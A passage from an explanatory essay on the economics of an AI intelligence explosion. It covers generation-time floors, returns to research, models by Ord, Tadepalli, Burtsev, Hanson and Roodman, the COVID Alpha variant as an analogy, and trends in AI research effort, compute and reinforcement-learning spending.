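He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite period. It is surprisingly hard to meet: generation times that shrink towards zero as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it, because their sum grows without limit. The condition on gains is much easier to meet, since even gains that shrink in that same sequence add up to infinity. Both conditions must hold. If generation times fall as 1/n, there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. If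 they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

Shrinking doubling times therefore show that growth is super-exponential, but they don't prove that it is singular. The doubling time depends on both the length of each loop and the size of the gain it produces. In the six-month example, the generation time never changes, but the doubling time shrinks towards zero because the gains keep getting larger.

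Solomonoff's thought experiment, in which chip speeds double in two years, then in one, then in half a year, meets both conditions. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first loop takes two years, all the loops together take about 39 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

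Now suppose that no new generation of chips can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and more than 500 million times as fast after ten. Had every doubling taken two years, they would be only 32 times as fast after ten. With the three-month minimum, there is no singularity, and growth eventually becomes exponential at a rate of sixteenfold a year.

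A floor seems very likely. Ord notes that the loops that could improve AI take anywhere from decades (a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology) to months (better ways of training a model from scratch) to seconds (changes to the software that surrounds a model). The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless something else changes too. Nobody knows how low the floor is for the loops that matter most. Ord's theorem rules out a literal singularity wherever there is a floor, but not a takeoff. Even if AI made research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

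### From human speed to machine speed

Ord finds it plausible that growth will go from exponential at human speed to exponential at machine speed, and then level off. This path follows if each loop improves A by a roughly constant proportion while the generation time falls to a minimum. The growth rate rises while AI systems are shortening the loop, and stops rising once the loop is as short as it can get.

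For example, suppose that each loop improves A by 40%, that the first loop takes six months, and that each later loop is 10% shorter than the one before until loops take one month. At first, A doubles in about a year. Loops shorten to a month after 17 loops, which take just over four years and multiply A by about 300. From then on, A doubles about every two months, and after five years it is about 9,000 times its starting value. Without the one-month minimum, infinitely many loops would fit into those five years, and A would grow without limit as the five-year mark approached.

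The final levelling-off could come well before the limits of intelligence. Training data may not contain enough information about some fields, and even the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best system that could run on the same chips. Two self-improving systems could therefore stop improving at very different levels.

Up to this final phase, the path looks much like that of the composition effect, with one bend between two straight stretches on a logarithmic scale. But in Ord's account, nothing grows at machine speed until the loop has shortened. The final rate depends on how much improvement each loop produces and how short the loop can get. A forecaster has to estimate both from knowledge of the research process, such as how long training runs and experiments must take.

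In a change of mix, the gap between two constant growth rates determines how long the transition takes, whereas in Ord's account that time depends on how quickly AI systems take over the slow steps in the loop. A single slow step that still needs people could keep the generation time long for years, and automating that step could then shorten the loop abruptly.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

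In Jones's equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer-science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same assumption, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

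Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are complements. AI progress raises both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research. With compute and human researchers fixed, an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. At Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks could raise total research output at most about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Capability therefore has to keep improving to raise this maximum. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because the same amount of AI labour has to spread over more and more tasks.

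This answers part of the objection from complements, which assumes that the inputs' weights never change. In Tadepalli's model the weight on human work keeps shrinking, and if it shrinks fast enough, growth can accelerate even if AI never does every task. Davidson and colleagues' finding about bottlenecks depends on the same condition.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI could not yet do. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both are above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He says this figure depends on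 the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations.

The capability estimate relies on strong assumptions, above all that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that AI will keep automating the same fraction of the remaining work with every doubling, however long the remaining tasks are. It is less sensitive to how well tasks substitute for one another: even with no substitution, Tadepalli's formula with his other central values would give capability returns of about 1.35. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the loop. It also assumes no delay, which Ord disputes, and this makes every explosion in the model singular.

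### Delay and a hardening frontier

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in the equation and lets research get harder at a changing rate. It takes the amount by which a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity, then multiplies this by the fraction that makes it through testing, integration and training into the next system. Dividing the result by the rate at which further progress gets harder gives a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease. If this number is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects fade.

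If all three quantities are constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's equation reduces to the standard model and his reproduction number to λ/β. He also describes how the threshold behaves when conditions change. In his basic model, more money, compute or human effort speeds up research but does not move the loop across the threshold, because it speeds up the gains and the hardening equally. The reproduction number can therefore be below 1 when progress is fast, or above 1 when progress is slow.

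Delay doesn't move the threshold either, but it limits how fast a small gain can be amplified. However quickly research proceeds, the growth rate of the gain's effect cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a delay of six months and a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect takes at least ten months to double. With a reproduction number of 1.1, it takes more than three and a half years, and a forecaster could easily mistake the early stages for ordinary progress.

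If one approach to AI has a limited stock of discoveries, progress gets harder without bound as researchers use them up, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, which ends the amplification. A new approach can then raise the number again, so there may be several bursts instead of one continuous explosion. Burtsev's model differs here from Jones-type models with fixed returns, in which a loop that starts above the threshold stays above it.

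In Burtsev's simulations without feedback, AI reaches a lower threshold of general ability after 24 years and a higher one 72 years after that. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never exceeds 1, brings the lower threshold forward by less than three years but the higher one by about 22. The strongest feedback he tries shrinks the 72-year gap to less than six months. These dates are not forecasts, because he chose the thresholds and feedback strengths for illustration and no direct measurements of the feedback exist.

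He also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another, where improvements can amplify across the group even if no laboratory could sustain them alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each passes on gains worth 0.5 to the other. Ignoring delays, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1. Measuring only one company's loop could therefore give false reassurance about the industry, just as measuring only the software loop could in Davidson and colleagues' model.

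### Why a short record cannot settle the question

In the standard model, we could tell whether growth is singular by measuring whether a 1% rise in A currently raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, because the exponent never changes. Ord shows that this test is not decisive without that assumption, because the answer depends on the whole future relationship between A and its speed of improvement. A short record covers only a small part of that relationship.

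His example is the equation dA/dt = kA ln A, which could describe a growing population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows. When A is about 148, a 1% rise in A raises the speed of improvement by 1.2%, as in the worked case with the 7.2-year limit. But here the 1.2% falls towards 1% as A grows, and A never becomes infinite in finite time. The opposite error is also possible, because a bottleneck could keep returns below 1 for years until someone removes it and they rise above 1.

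A change of mix can pass the same test without feedback. In the earlier example of 999 units that double every year and one unit that doubles every three months, a 1% rise in the total at year 3 comes with a rise of about 1.5% in the speed at which it grows. An observer who fitted the standard model at that moment would get an exponent of 1.5 and predict a singularity within about a year and a half, but the growth rate would soon level off.

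Near the threshold, measurement error makes it even harder to predict whether growth will lead to a singularity. If A starts at one doubling a year, it reaches a singularity after 29 years with an exponent of 1.05 but never reaches one with an exponent of 0.95. After two years, A would have multiplied by 4.2 in the first case and by 3.8 in the second, and measures of AI capability are rarely precise enough to distinguish the two.

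Returns above 1 are still evidence for a runaway loop, and returns below 1 are evidence against it. But Ord thinks forecasters should also track how the returns are changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time (the time to build a successor) can fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Forecasters could use these reports to spot a floor on generation time long before it appeared in any capability trend. If generation time stopped falling while AI systems did more and more of the work, the remaining delay would have to come from something that more AI labour had not shortened.

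## Past accelerations in world output and in epidemics

World product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some economists attribute this acceleration to a composition effect, in which faster-growing parts of the economy make up an increasing share of the total. Others argue that the economy grows faster because it gets larger.

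### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) took the first approach. It uses a series of 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to around 2000. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, but Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence.

He first fitted a sum of exponentials to the data. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, a single curve that would have reached infinity in 2004. He then replaced the sum with a CES combination, which allows one mode of growth to give way to the next either suddenly or gradually. This gave an average error of 1.7% with three terms and eight adjustable numbers, the same number as in the four-term sum.

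| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, CES fit | Growth of world product due to the mode, CES fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 190-fold |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 590-fold so far |

In both fits, farming overtakes hunting a little after 5000 BC. Industry becomes the largest term in 1903 in the plain sum, but not until 2020 in the CES fit. Hanson found no natural meaning for the term that doubles every 58 years. It seems to be there only because the industrial transition was slower than a plain sum of farming and industry allows.

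The CES fit accounts for that slowness by giving each transition its own power (ρ in the earlier notation). Hanson lets the power exceed 1, which brings output close to the larger term and makes the switch sharper than in a plain sum. He estimates 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. Farming therefore substituted for hunting, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms. Hanson counts any power below 1 as complementarity, whereas in the earlier notation 0.094 would still mean weak substitution, close to a simple product.

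The two powers strongly affect the shape of the transitions. With Hanson's parameters, farming's weight in the growth rate took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, less than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or 68 of its doubling times. In a plain sum with the same growth rates, industry's rise would have taken 40 years. So even a mode that grows over a hundred times faster than its predecessor need not produce a sudden takeoff.

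### Could anyone have seen industry coming?

If the new mode was already growing inside the old economy, someone might have measured it early. Hanson looked for processes that grew at the industrial rate before the whole economy did, and found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He considers this weak evidence that the specialised exchange of knowledge drives the current mode. The doubling time also depends on the measure, since important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every ten.

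An observer in 1750 would have had little reason to single out journals from other fast-growing processes. Hanson points out that many processes grow much faster than the economy, and that almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one reshapes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match it. Finding a small, fast-growing part is therefore weak evidence of a coming takeoff unless there is some reason to think it will escape those limits.

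Another problem with a literal sum is that, as Roodman (2020) remarks in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. But the industrial term doubles every 15 years, so about thirty doublings before 1903, in the fifteenth century, it would have been smaller than the output of one person living at subsistence. Something must have started it. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, in which case there would have been nothing to measure before that threshold.

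Hanson tested how well his models forecast by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicts that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it puts the industrial crossover at 2060 instead of 2020. The growth rate was easier to estimate than this date, as the model's doubling time for industry hardly changes, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3.

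The success of the plain sum is less impressive than it looks, because in that fit industry overtakes the other terms in 1903 and so already made up nearly half of the total by 1900. A harder test would use data from a time when industry was still a few per cent of the economy. Hanson also chose the form of the model knowing the whole history. Both versions have since overestimated growth. On his parameters, world product should have multiplied by about 2.4 (plain sum) or 2.7 (CES) between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

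### A possible next mode

Hanson treats the growth of animal brains as a growth mode before hunting, and in the CES fit brain size doubled every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times faster, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If a fourth transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. How closely these three factors agree depends on the choice of fit. The same reasoning applied to the sum of four exponentials gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

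The start date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode ended after enlarging the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Estimates based on how many times each mode's own term doubled while that mode was dominant give 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120.

Two or three past transitions are a tiny sample, and nothing guarantees that another will follow. In the May 2000 version, Hanson wrote that if one takes the model seriously and expects new transitions to resemble old ones, it is hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change will probably come within a century. In his more cautious December 2000 revision, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

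### One accelerating curve

The rival reading of history is that growth accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argues that larger populations produce more new ideas, and that for most of history better technology allowed more people to survive. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In support, Kremer reports that among societies with no access to one another's technology, those with larger initial populations later grew faster.

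Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applies a similar idea to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He explains the feedback with a toy economy in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Suppose reinvestment doubles all four inputs in a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Four times as much reinvestment then triples each input in the next generation, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

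Roodman's statistical model adds random shocks to this kind of growth. He estimates that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of world product, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. This is the standard feedback model with an exponent of 1.55, which leads to singular growth. Starting from the 2019 level, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman does not expect this to happen, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods and could either surge or collapse.

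Roodman's model of accelerating growth fits the long record well, but its predictions are too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the last few decades. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when he included all the earlier data each time. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

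In a comment on an essay by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, all of which may be in the past. He adds that episodic acceleration doesn't rule out an explosion. If each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and ends after a similar amount of growth, Hanson's pattern would also produce infinitely many revolutions in a finite time.

### How much of the early record is data

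Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the sources behind these curves and found that most growth estimates for premodern times are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A paper on long-run world output hosted by Equitable Growth warns that population estimates from different authorities can be similar without being correct.

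Estimates of early output require further assumptions. De Long calculated output per person from population growth using a simple formula, and the first value in Roodman's series is a population of four million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. A curve fitted to such estimates partly reflects these assumptions.

Small errors in the population estimates can even reverse the conclusion. Kremer's series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, a clear acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was one and a half times as high, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed instead. Paul Christiano, who disputes most of Garfinkel's conclusions, agrees that the real errors could easily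 be larger than this.

Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing trend of accelerating growth. Christiano replies that three exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one curve, and that they fit terribly after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries doesn't have to look like a sum of two exponentials, and that even the data after 1500 are poor. His answer keeps the idea of separate growth modes plausible but makes it harder to test.

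The two men agree more about farming. Christiano accepts that if total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, its growth rate could change abruptly when grown food overtakes found food. He thinks something similar is plausible for AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it reached 10% of the economy, and ten points a year or two later. He still thinks this is probably too slow to count as a fast takeoff by his definition.

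The recent slowdown is better documented than anything before 1700. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the loop from ideas to output to people broke after about 1880, when families began to have fewer children as output rose. Economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. This explanation accounts for the feedback theory's failed prediction of infinite output, and implies that acceleration could resume if AI systems made up for the missing population growth. But it shows that a loop can run for thousands of years and then stop because people change their behavior.

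### A fast variant inside a falling epidemic

In the winter of 2020–21, health authorities could count the fast-growing part of an epidemic almost in real time, whereas nobody had counted farming or industry separately while they were still small. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, also called B.1.1.7, emerged in south-east England in September 2020. England was in lockdown from 5 November to 2 December, and national cases fell in the second half of November. Infections in Kent did not fall, and Public Health England found the variant in early December while investigating why.

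Alpha was easy to count because several large laboratories used a test for three of the virus's genes, and a mutation in Alpha happened to make one of them undetectable. Researchers could therefore estimate the variant's share from ordinary test results, including old ones, without waiting for genetic sequencing. By 18 December, NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, had genetic evidence that Alpha's growth rate was 71% higher than that of other variants.

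Nicholas Davies and colleagues, in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (2021), estimated that each Alpha case infected 43% to 90% more people than a case of the older variants. Their two-strain model projected a large resurgence. They warned that without strict controls and much faster vaccination, England would have more COVID-19 hospital admissions and deaths in the first half of 2021 than in all of 2020.

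Cases surged in December, and England entered another lockdown in the first week of January. The lockdown reduced contact between people enough to shrink even the faster-spreading Alpha variant. Cases therefore fell steeply, although Alpha made up about 95% of new infections by mid-February.

Denmark is a clearer example of a fast-growing part hidden in a falling total. Its December lockdown cut daily cases from more than 3,000 in the middle of the month to a few hundred by early February. But Denmark sequenced a large proportion of its positive tests, and Alpha's share of them rose from about 4% in the first full week of January to about 20% in the last. Anyone who extended only the totals would have expected the epidemic to fade away.

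Those two shares are enough to forecast when Alpha would catch up with all other variants combined. The ratio of Alpha to the others rose sixfold in three weeks, from about 1:24 to 1:4, or by a factor of 1.8 a week. At that rate, Alpha would catch up a little over two weeks later, around 13 February, and it did so in the middle of that month.

In early February, Camilla Holten Møller, who led the modelling group at Denmark's public health institute, told *Science* that the falling case numbers were the calm before the storm. She expected Alpha to become dominant that month and then push total cases up despite the lockdown. Total cases did stop falling and rose slightly in March, but they did not surge. Denmark reopened only in stages, tested people on a huge scale and was vaccinating the oldest first.

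The variant's share was easier to predict than the number of cases, because restrictions lowered both growth rates but changed the gap between them much less. Forecasters who counted the strains separately could predict the crossover weeks ahead, while total cases were still falling. To predict how many people would fall ill afterwards, they also needed to know how governments and the public would respond to the warning.

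## Inputs to AI research that grow at different rates

Adding AI systems' research to people's requires deciding how much machine work equals a person's, whereas epidemiologists could simply add cases of Alpha to cases of the older variants. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. They argue that total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once AI's contribution is comparable with the human one, the growth rate of the total has to jump.

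### The crossover in research effort

The paper estimates that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. Suppose that AI systems start with 1% of all research effort and that human effort grows by 5% a year. That starting share is close to the one in an illustration in the paper, which has 100,000 expert-level AI researchers alongside about ten million human ones.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | AI share |
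|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 19% |
| 2 | 109 | 625 | 734 | 85% |
| 3 | 115 | 15,625 | 15,740 | 99% |

The crossover comes after ln 99 / (ln 25 − ln 1.05), or 1.45 years. The total grows at about 8% a year at the start, and by the crossover it is growing fast enough to multiply by five in a year if that rate held.

The paper also describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings, the ratio is only about 80, since AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years. The choice of measure affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing the annual rate by 100 gives 24% a year, and AI effort starting from 1% would take 28 years to overtake human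 effort. Dividing the continuous growth rate by 100 gives about 3% a year, and AI effort would never catch up.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

The figure comes from multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running AI models by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run them.

The efficiency gain is more doubtful than the growth in computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer it partly from prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025, a small model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper, by a factor of 1.35 a year according to the paper, and the growth in computing power already includes better chips. Removing this overlap lowers the combined growth factor from 25 to between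 18 and 19. Also, a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a knowledge test is still far from being able to do research.

Their other argument starts from "effective training compute", which grows more than tenfold a year because training runs grow 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The main text assumes that each doubling of effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. A footnote gives two conflicting pieces of evidence for this. In a simple board game, ten times as much training cut the computation needed during play about 15-fold. For language models, according to the footnote, halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. If so, a tenfold gain in effective training compute cuts running costs only about threefold, and AI effort grows roughly eightfold a year.

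The underlying trends have mostly held up since the paper appeared. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so tenfold is near the cautious end. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so the growth in raw computing power may understate the growth in AI workers.

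If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the newer figures imply 10-fold to 50-fold growth in AI effort, depending mainly on how much training gains reduce the cost of running models.

| Yearly growth of AI effort | Basis | Time from a 1% share to the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | Newer trends, the main text's conversion | 14 months |
| 25-fold | The paper's estimate | 17 months |
| 10-fold | Newer trends, the footnote's conversion | 24 months |
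| 5-fold | The paper's conservative scenario | 35 months |

The argument therefore holds even if the 25-fold figure is far off. It isn't very sensitive to the other inputs either. At 25-fold growth, starting from a share of 0.1% rather than 1% would delay the crossover by nine months. The human figure covers all research, and the number of people working on AI has probably grown faster. But even if that number doubled every year, the crossover would come only about four months later. The calculation doesn't show when AI will reach 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity with human researchers is likely within two decades and could come well within one.

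### Whether more copies mean more research

AI effort can be added to human effort by definition, because the paper measures it in human equivalents. Imperfect substitution could still affect the growth rate of AI effort, because 25 times as many AI researchers may not contribute 25 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that they do, but acknowledge in a footnote that there is room for disagreement.

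Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made an argument about programming at Anthropic: if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot do. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their output by spending all their time on the other work. AI effort, measured in human equivalents, would then reach the crossover, where it equals human effort, but would not pass it, however many copies of the AI were running.

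Few people expect such a strict bottleneck to last, and in Tadepalli's model it loosens as AI learns to do more of the tasks. But for AI's contribution to grow 25-fold, and not just its population, AI has to keep taking over whatever work is limiting the rest.

Duplication is a milder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that using 100 times as many researchers for a year speeds up research only about 30 times. They cite evidence that roughly half of this apparent loss comes from less able people entering research as the profession expands, which wouldn't apply to copies of one AI system. But one of their examples is a reason to think that 25 times as many AI systems of the same ability may be worth much less than 25 times as much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the world" at chess, even though four world-class players suggested moves for the other side and tens of thousands of people voted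 on them. They use the game to argue that smarter AI would be worth more than extra AI.

The paper's conclusion about technology allows for large losses of this kind. In its model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires total research effort to double about once a year, while AI effort grows fivefold a year in the conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory equipment, physical labour and experiments that take a fixed time will make the real speed-up smaller than their simple model predicts, but they doubt that these will prevent a century of progress in a decade. The conclusion would hold even with steep diminishing returns, but not with a strict bottleneck, because effort would then stop growing.

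### Chips, power and money

At 25-fold growth, AI effort has to increase about 100-fold to go from a 1% share to the crossover. Computing power has to grow roughly fourfold, and efficiency gains provide the rest. At 10-fold growth, computing power has to grow about sevenfold. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to stop growth after the crossover than to prevent the crossover, unless AI starts from a far smaller share.

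The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

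The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years.

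The AI companies' computing power comes out of a limited world supply, so it cannot raise the total's growth rate to its own, as the fastest-growing part of a simple sum does. Once it has absorbed the rest of the supply, it can grow only as fast as the total. After that, the companies could keep growing fourfold a year only if world spending on chips and data centres more than doubled annually. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If spending doesn't double, growth will probably slow rather than stop, because even flat spending adds chips every year.

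OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. That is about 4,000-fold a year, far faster than chips or efficiency grow. Most of the increase must therefore come from researchers adopting the agents and from chips moving to this use, and neither can continue indefinitely.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

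Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

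OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for RL on its model o3 as on o1, which it had released four months earlier. That is equivalent to growing a thousandfold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Ord notes in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that developers could at first multiply RL compute by 10 or 100 before doubling the total compute used to train a model. But if RL starts at 1% of a compute budget that grows fourfold a year, and RL grows a thousandfold a year, it takes up the whole budget in ten months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument in 2025 and expected growth in RL compute to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, probably by 2026.

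On mathematics tests, scores have risen by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so the speed of improvement depends on how fast that compute is growing. Progress therefore accelerates when a rapid expansion of RL compute begins and slows when it ends, whereas a sum of exponentials bends late. If RL compute goes from growing 1,000-fold a year to fourfold, its contribution to the speed of improvement falls by a factor of five (ln 1,000 / ln 4). Models keep the ability they have gained, but a forecast fitted to the years of expansion will be too high. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of spending on compute.

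How much RL contributed is uncertain. Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale?* that the tenfold increase in RL training from o1 to o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Still, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that its improvements over 18 months therefore came only from RL and other post-training.

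A rough calculation suggests that RL compute had little room left for rapid growth by the end of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, used about 6 × 10²³ operations for RL. If o1 used about the same and o3 ten times as much, and if GPT-5 used ten times as much again, as Ord's comparison suggests, then GPT-5's RL took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest known training run of any kind, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Another tenfold increase in RL would have closed that gap. But o1 was probably a larger model than R1, so the true gap may have been smaller.

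The direct evidence from 2026 points the same way but is poor. Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, an early 2026 newsletter, states without a source that post-training takes 80% of the compute used to train leading models. If that is right, RL compute can grow by a factor of only 1.25 more than total training compute, or somewhat more if other kinds of post-training shrink. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent more on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than on pre-training the underlying model. Neither is a measurement from one of the largest developers.

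Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines the accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that most of their research compute goes to something other than the final training of released models. A company could keep its RL compute growing quickly for a while by taking chips from experiments, but this would slow its research.

The period when RL could be scaled up at little expense has therefore probably ended, or nearly ended. AI progress as a whole has not necessarily slowed, because something else may now be driving it. According to Globaia's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent speed-up to AI's help with research and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. That finding alone does not rule out a contribution from RL's growing share of the same compute.

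### Revenue as a test of the composition effect

Revenue pays for much of this computing power and, unlike research effort, has separate figures for its slow-growing and fast-growing parts. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total grew.

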